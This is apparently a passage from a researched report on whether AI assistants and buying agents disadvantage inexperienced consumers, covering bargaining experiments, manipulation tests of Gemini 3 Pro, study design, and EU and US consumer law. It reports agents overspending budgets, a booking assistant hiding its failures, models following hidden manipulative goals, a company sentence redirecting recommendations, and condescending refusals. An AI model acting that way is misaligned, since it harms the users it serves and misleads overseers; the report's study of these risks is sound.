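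In tests of newer models, the quality of answers depended partly on how people wrote. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying fluency and collected answers from 34 models. Spelling mistakes in a request hardly carried over into the answer, but vague or poorly organised requests got vaguer and less organised answers.

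Fluency had several dimensions, each with four levels. Moving up one level on a dimension raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If the steps are equal, moving from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. That is small for one dimension, but people who write poorly in one respect often do so in others, and the differences add up.

This finding may apply to novices who write perfect English. Someone who has never bought insurance may not know to mention the excess or the length of cover, so her request will have as little detail as one from a person who lacks the vocabulary. An expert would get a better answer from the same assistant because her request would include those details. The study didn't test this. An assistant that asked follow-up questions could close much of the gap.

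In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) observed real people using a GPT-4o customer-service agent to change orders and return goods. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, and experience with AI, so inexperience with AI does not seem to explain it. Younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria did about as well as younger Americans.

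Unequal service may do more damage than a sales pitch, because a failed return can cost a customer the price of the goods. It also affects people who are good at resisting persuasion. But these studies compare users by education, language and dialect, and none compares people new to a market with people who know it.

### Scam shops and advertisements

Newcomers may also ask the questions that lead to the riskiest answers. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky website in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real shops, took over the names of defunct ones or sold counterfeits. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper.

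Someone who regularly buys from a brand already knows its website and has little reason to ask a chatbot for it. Newcomers are therefore more exposed, even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. The risk was greatest for smaller brands, whose real websites newcomers are also less likely to recognise.

If a company showed advertisements only on its free plan, newcomers to AI would see them, while many regular users would pay to avoid them. But a regular user who stayed on the free plan might have ten times as many conversations as a newcomer, and see far more advertisements. The average newcomer could therefore see more or fewer advertisements than the average regular user, depending on how many regular users pay.

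### Agents that buy and bargain

An agent could spare a novice from judging the offers herself. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents bargain over real products such as phones, cars and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its owner's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds.

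When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models tested, represented both sides, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. When the much weaker GPT-3.5 represented the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%. On a $30,000 car, that would cost the buyer about $940. Sellers with weak agents lost even more, earning 7% to 14% less than in the evenly matched negotiations.

The seller's agent generally affected the price more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, switching the buyer's agent changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, switching the seller's agent changed it by up to 14.9 points. A shopper who paid for a better agent might therefore recover only part of what she lost when the shop upgraded its own.

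Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that could run on a consumer's own computer, exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the strongest models. When the budget was well above the retail price, several weaker agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. All of these models are now old, so the mistakes may be rarer today.

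The owner's experience still matters in setting the budget. Agents with low budgets got larger discounts, and the lowest and highest discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Part of that is probably automatic, because an agent with little money can buy only at a low price. But agents with plenty of money also tended to accept the first affordable offer. An experienced buyer knows what a phone should cost and can set a tight limit, while a novice may set it too high just to be safe.

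### Did people notice a worse agent?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar experiment with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them without further human involvement. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

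Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less than those represented by Haiku, and sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more. Those differences are 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

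People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the experiment can't rule out that some noticed a difference. But the participants worked at an AI company and presumably knew far more about AI than most shoppers, yet they did not clearly recognise the worse agent.

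Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. That is encouraging for people who are bad at haggling. But Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's characteristics and instructions affected how well their agents performed.

Neither experiment included a seller who set out to deceive the agent, but researchers have built artificial markets where they can test this. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay, and researchers can measure both the benefits and the agents' vulnerability to manipulation. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a mock shop where researchers can randomly change product listings and observe what an agent picks. If a change that adds no useful information makes the agent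 choose a different product, a real seller could exploit the same weakness with every customer who uses that model.

### Borrowed expertise or a hidden weakness?

Agents could help novices by giving them an expert's judgement. An agent can read every contract and compare every lender, even when the user has to decide tonight. The savings could be large where people now get poor advice, as in the loan audits. An agent that bargained badly would still help if it found the cheapest suitable loan.

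The case against using an agent is that it replaces the buyer's own weakness with that of software she can't check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices shopping alone overpay by 10% and experienced buyers by 3%. If both use an agent that overpays by 4%, the gap disappears and novices save money. If novices can afford only a weaker agent that overpays by 6%, the gap returns, but they still do better than they did alone. The danger is an agent that overpays by 15%, which is worse than novices do alone. Joseph would see from a receipt or two that something was wrong, but Amina might use the agent for years without noticing.

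The first argument currently looks stronger, at least for ordinary purchases. The price differences between good and bad agents in these experiments were modest compared with the cost of the mistakes people make when they buy unfamiliar financial products. But that assumes the agent works for the buyer. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a single sentence from a company made most models recommend the option they would otherwise have advised against. A lender that offered Amina a free "personal loan agent" could add such a sentence without her seeing it.

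Asking a second assistant from a different company would take her a minute and might uncover the cheaper loan. It would help less if both assistants missed the loan for the same reason, such as relying on the same misleading website. It also wouldn't show whether an agent had done what it reported, as with the booking assistant that hid its failures, so she would have to check the booking or the loan contract herself.

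## How should tests for manipulation take inexperience into account?

Amina would have less to check if the assistant's developer had already tested it on people like her. Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation on people who already do paid tasks online, and its main published study gives no separate results for novices. To find out whether a model sways novices more, a developer would need to recruit different participants, give them a choice with a right answer, and include far more people than a test of the average effect requires.

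### A test on 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the American finance study, for example, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, learned more about the funds, and then divided the money again. They could also stake a $1 bonus on their choice.

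About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option and an instruction not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to a version with a hidden goal and an instruction to use manipulative tactics.

The researchers measured the model's behaviour separately from its effects. To measure manipulative propensity, they had another language model count the replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. To measure efficacy, they compared how often people changed their minds or committed money after a conversation with how often they did so after reading the cards.

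Tactics were counted only in the conversations about public policy. In those, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had been told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had been given only the hidden goal. But the extra manipulation won over few extra people. The table shows how many of the people who started out against the promoted option ended up favouring it.

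| Subject | Read cards | Talked to AI with a hidden goal | Talked to AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, the difference between the last two columns could easily be due to chance. In health, the instruction to manipulate made a difference, and without it the model did no better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changed minds, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

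A model could use the same tactics on everyone and still sway novices more, and counting tactics would miss the difference. The count is also unreliable in difficult cases. The model that did the counting was right about 95% of clear-cut examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. And the eight tactics don't include underselling the alternatives, which best predicted people's choices in the e-book experiment. Developers will still be tempted to rely on counting because it is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

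### Why country is a poor measure of experience

The differences between India and the other two countries, which appeared in 22 of 24 comparisons, are not evidence about people who are newer to digital markets. One reason, among others, is that the comparisons pool people who talked to the AI with people who read cards.

Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-work platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. An Indian who earns money this way may have more practice with digital services than the average Briton. The materials also differed by country, with Indian participants considering farm subsidies and the status of gig workers, while Americans considered public broadcasting and facial recognition. The steady fund gained about 12% in a good year in the Indian version and 8% in the other versions.

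In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to take some action, but less likely to become firmer in their original view, so the results don't show that they were simply more or less susceptible. Local politics, attitudes to surveys or the value of the bonus could each produce this pattern. The researchers use the comparison to argue that a developer shouldn't assume a result from one country holds in another, and it is good evidence for that.

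### Questions asked but not analysed

After the task, participants in the same studies rated their own ability to use AI, and those in the finance studies also answered three standard questions about interest, inflation and spreading risk. Akbulut and colleagues do not report results broken down by these answers, so readers can't tell whether people who knew less about AI or money were easier to sway.

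The finance studies included 3,309 people, enough for a first look. If the knowledge questions split them roughly in half, a comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the AI's effect on whether people staked their bonus. For changes of mind, the difference would have to be about 15 points, because only people who started on the other side could change their minds. The researchers say they aim to release their data, so others may be able to run this comparison. They should run it within each country to avoid mistaking differences between countries for differences in knowledge.

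Such an analysis would still have a weakness, because participants answered the questions after the conversation. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat with a fluent assistant may rate her own skill with AI more highly. If the manipulative version made people feel more competent, some of the novices it swayed would be counted as experienced, which would distort the comparison. The three questions about money have right answers, so this problem is less likely to affect them.

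### People whom these tests miss

To join an online study, a person has to find the platform, open an account, follow written instructions and receive money electronically. Someone who got her first smartphone last month is unlikely to do all of this. Online samples include people who have never taken out a loan by phone, but hardly any who are new to digital technology in general.

Developers can ask a language model to play the kinds of people missing from a test. Akbulut and colleagues did this as a supplement, simulating four kinds of user, one for each combination of low or high expertise and low or high resistance. For the user low in both, they told the model that it knew little about the subject and tended to accept the assistant's advice. A test like this can't reveal whether novices are easy to persuade, because whoever wrote the instructions decided in advance how readily the simulated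 novices would accept advice.

The model under test also behaved differently with simulated users. It used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 22.3% when given only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often the model manipulates people.

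Simulation is still useful for checking whether a model has learned to target novices. A developer can change one sentence, such as the mention of a first loan, and compare the tactics in the replies, as Jiang and colleagues did. The published results of this study don't separate simulated users by expertise, so they don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro used more tactics on the less expert ones.

### Changing a mind is not the same as causing a loss

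In the finance studies, a cautious person might reasonably prefer the steady fund and a young saver the risky one, so someone who switched after talking to the AI could be better or worse off. The same is true of the supplements in the health studies, where one worked faster and the other had fewer side effects. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy because ordinary good arguments could also have changed people's minds.

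The researchers had an ethical reason to avoid real losses, since studies should not harm the people who take part. But a test can include a small loss that the researchers cover.

### A better test

Suppose each participant receives $20 and plays a trader who must borrow $50 for a month. Two lenders offer loans that differ only in price. One charges $4 in interest, and the other charges $2 in interest plus a $5 fee. Participants pay the cost from their $20 and keep the rest, so anyone who picks the second lender keeps $3 less. Because the second loan costs more and is no better in any other way, it is a dominated option, and there is no complete and accurate argument for choosing it.

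A random third of the participants choose a loan alone, a third talk to an assistant that advises them honestly, and a third talk to one with secret instructions to promote the more expensive loan. Comparing the first two groups shows whether honest advice helps novices, which a developer needs to know before restricting it. At the end, the researchers explain the deception and refund the $3.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

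| Group | Chose the dearer loan after honest advice | Chose it after biased advice | Effect of the bias | Average loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 25% | 55% | 30 points | $0.90 |
| Experienced borrowers | 10% | 30% | 20 points | $0.60 |

The main difficulty is finding novices. Researchers would have to recruit them where they start out, such as in phone shops, microfinance branches and computer classes for adults, or among a lender's new applicants. Some participants would need help with reading or typing. The helpers should not know which assistant a participant is using, or they may steer the participant too.

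The test should also record each kind of experience before the conversation. It should ask separately how many loans people have taken by phone, how often they bought something online last year, how long they have had a smartphone and how often they use a chatbot. A trader and her nephew would answer these questions very differently. A few practical exercises, such as finding the fee in a short contract, would show whether people have learned from that experience. The test should also record income, age and schooling, so that analysts can check whether these explain a gap that seems to come from inexperience.

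Even then, novices will differ from experienced borrowers in ways nobody has recorded. Researchers can't take away a regular borrower's experience, but they can give practice to a random half of the novices by first having them choose between several other pairs of loans and showing them what each choice cost. Any later difference between the halves would be due to practice. This would show only what a few minutes of experience can do, but it would avoid the usual problem that people who become experienced may already differ from those who don't.

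Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of regret, since people in the investment-fund experiment were fairly satisfied with bad advice. A better test would show participants the two total prices side by side a week later and let them switch lenders. Those who switch have recognised a mistake, but the others may have had a reason for their choice or may not care about a $3 difference.

A laboratory test also can't measure exposure, because the researchers decide who gets the conversation. The company running the assistant can use its records to measure how often the assistant recommends loans to first-time and repeat customers, and how much each group pays in fees over the following months. Comparing these results with those of randomly chosen customers who get a neutral assistant would give the expected loss in actual use.

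### How many people it would take

The usual way to plan such a study is to ask how large an effect it would have an 80% chance of detecting. With 400 people in each arm and an outcome near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two arms, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.25/400 + 0.25/400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

A study can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times as large as its standard error, which here is 10 points.

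Suppose half the participants are novices. Each group then has only 200 people per arm, so the standard error of its effect is 5 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two effects is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. That is twice the original 3.5, so, as with the dark-pattern experiments, detecting a 10-point gap takes four times as many people, or 1,600 per arm.

The number rises quickly if novices are scarce. When a share *s* of the participants are novices, the study needs

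people per arm = 400 / (*s* × (1 − *s*)).

| Share of novices | People needed per arm | Novices among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 | 800 |
| 25% | about 2,130 | about 530 |
| 10% | about 4,440 | about 440 |
| 4.5% | about 9,310 | about 420 |
| 1% | about 40,400 | about 400 |

The last two rows correspond to the shares of people who had never used AI in the e-book and investment-fund samples. A developer relying on such samples would need tens of thousands of participants, nearly all of them experienced, to learn about a few hundred novices. Recruiting 800 novices per arm in person could well be cheaper. Detecting a gap of 5 points would require four times as many people, or 6,400 per arm with equal numbers of novices and experienced users.

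Separating the effects of different kinds of experience requires more participants. If 80% of people new to AI are also new to buying online, and 80% of those used to AI are used to buying online, the required sample rises from 1,600 to 2,500 because the two effects are hard to tell apart. The cheapest remedy is to recruit people who have one kind of experience but not the other, such as daily chatbot users who have never borrowed and regular borrowers who have never used a chatbot.

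Researchers sometimes save money by having each person make many choices. DuBois and Guzman (2026), in *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, registered an experiment in which about 100 people shop for second-hand electronics, half of them with help from an AI assistant. Each person makes nine choices among five listings, some of which have warning signs such as a suspiciously low price. They plan to compare results by experience with such marketplaces, familiarity with the product and earlier use of AI, which are the right distinctions.

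But the sample is far too small for these comparisons. Even if all nine of a person's choices were treated as independent, which overstates the information they contain, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 19 points or more between two groups of equal size. Repeated choices are also a problem for research on novices, because participants are no longer new to the task after eight rounds. The experiment tests whether AI helps people avoid scams, so it would not measure susceptibility to an assistant that works for the seller.

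### What European law counts as vulnerability

If a test found that an assistant cost novices 50% more per conversation than it cost experienced users, whether that broke any rule would usually depend on something other than the novices' inexperience.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Inexperience isn't on that list. Someone who had never signed a credit agreement wouldn't be covered for that reason alone, though a very poor person might be covered because of her economic situation. The article also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques aimed at anyone, but as Akbulut and colleagues point out, both bans apply only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A $3 overpayment would hardly qualify, although losses that build up over years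 might.

European consumer law has no such threshold. The test under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a sales practice's likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That test suits Joseph better than Amina. But if a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the test is its likely effect on an average member of that group. An advertisement headed "Your first loan" would therefore have to be fair to a typical first-time borrower, while the same claim on a lender's home page would only have to be fair to a typical customer.

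The directive also protects groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the seller could have foreseen the effect on them. Credulity is the closest of these to inexperience, but an inexperienced person isn't always credulous. Amina could be suspicious of every lender and still not know what a normal fee is.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a new regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It isn't law yet. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. In the opening memorandum of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission argues that digital technology spreads unfair practices at scale and that vulnerable consumers suffer most.

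The proposal would widen the definition of vulnerability to include any "misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation as well as from belonging to a category such as older or disabled people. It is uncertain whether being new to a market would count, because courts may well consider a circumstance such as not knowing the price of a loan too ordinary to be grave.

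Novices would probably gain more from the parts of the proposal that apply to everyone. Article 10 would prohibit any business from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, so Amina could object to a false deadline without proving she was vulnerable. By contrast, Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices only when the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to collect extra data to find out. That protects privacy, but a lender whose software charges newcomers more could say it never knew who they were.

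A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed treating the exploitation of "digital asymmetry" as a breach of a trader's professional duties. A court would then look at the advantage the seller used, such as knowing which fees newcomers overlook, and would not need to decide what kind of person the buyer was. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation, asked for an updated definition of the average consumer. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) objected that the EU already has a mature framework built on established categories of vulnerability, and that new rules would fragment it.

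Companies can tell in advance who belongs to the established categories, but these categories match the evidence badly. Age predicts susceptibility inconsistently, and none of the categories would identify people who have never used a product before.

### The reasonable consumer in the United States

American courts decide whether marketing is deceptive by asking whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer. As in Europe, the test takes the audience into account. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission's policy has been to judge a practice aimed at a specific group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Inexperience can therefore count, but only if someone can show that the seller was aiming at novices.

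That is harder to show when software adapts the pitch to each customer. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Lauren Willis warns that companies can now divide consumers into small groups and deceive each slightly differently. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant, expects courts to rely more on surveys and other data as audiences become narrower.

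The outcome of a case can depend on which users the court considers. Suppose a chatbot's description of a late fee misleads 60% of novices and 10% of experienced borrowers, and novices are a fifth of its users. Overall it misleads 20% of users, and a court might conclude that a reasonable consumer would have understood it. If the court looked at novices alone, it would probably reach the opposite conclusion. But it would need separate results for novices, so developers and regulators have a practical reason to report results by experience.

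American law on financial products comes closer to an explicit test for inexperience. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's failure to understand a product's material risks, costs or conditions is abusive. This fits Amina's problem better than any list of vulnerable groups, because it depends on what she doesn't understand about this loan. It would also cover a repeat borrower who had never noticed the late fee.

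### What AI companies look for

Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) described this threshold as exploratory and said that it bases its tests of new models on evaluations like those by Akbulut and colleagues.

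The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation among the kinds of misuse that could cause large-scale harm. It also introduces lower thresholds, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. Google has set these for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. It may add others later.

The framework's general description of this risk does not take inexperience into account. A model that swayed novices twice as much as other people could stay below the threshold if novices were a small share of the test, or if each of them lost only a little. This omission is understandable in a document about catastrophes, and Google handles lesser risks through other policies. But a good result under this framework is almost no evidence that a lender's sales assistant built on the model is safe for first-time borrowers. In April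 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its own framework and left it mainly to its rules on how models should behave and how customers may use them.

The lender can run the test better than either company, because it knows which customers are new and what they end up paying. But it has the least reason to publish a bad result. A regulator could therefore require lenders to report fees and complaints separately for first-time and repeat customers, figures most of them must already be able to produce.

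### Protecting novices without shutting them out

A company that learns its assistant harms novices could respond by making it refuse to discuss loans with them. That would pass a test that counted only bad choices, but it could leave novices worse off. Suppose half of all novices pick the right loan when they choose alone, 75% do so with an honest assistant and 30% with a biased one. If *q* is the share of assistants that are biased, the average with an assistant is

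75% − 45% × *q*,

which stays above 50% as long as fewer than about 56% of assistants are biased. Below that point, a blanket refusal costs novices more good advice than it spares them bad advice. The randomised trial in Nigeria, where newcomers to a lender felt better after gaining access to credit, points to a similar cost of excluding them from the loans themselves.

Refusals can also be insulting. An older model, for example, told less educated users that a question was too technical for them. To treat novices differently, a company also has to identify them, which gives it a list of the people most likely to accept a bad offer. In its *Public consultation* response on EU consumer policy, the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority says that anyone can be vulnerable at times and that some groups may need targeted protection, but it also stresses that vulnerable people need access to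 markets.

Willis, the law professor, would prefer protections like a building code, which apply to everyone who enters. She doubts consumers can defend themselves with their own technology, because businesses would stay ahead of them. Rory Van Loo, another law professor quoted by Bloomberg Law, is more hopeful about AI agents that help people shop, but thinks the law should make sure the agents do help, since people may trust them too readily. Much like Willis, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the European proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

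For most of the tactics in this research, the building-code approach seems right. Joseph loses nothing if false deadlines are banned, or if the assistant must state the total price and the late fee before anyone accepts a loan. Such rules help novices most, without anyone having to identify them, and also help experienced customers who have missed something.

Rules that can harm some people are harder to justify applying to everyone. Making borrowers wait a day for their loans reduced defaults in Mexico, but it would hurt someone who needs to buy medicine tonight. A lender could let customers opt in to the delay, or apply it only to first loans above a certain size. Before making the delay compulsory, a regulator should test it on first-time borrowers and count both those who needed the money immediately and those who were glad of the wait.
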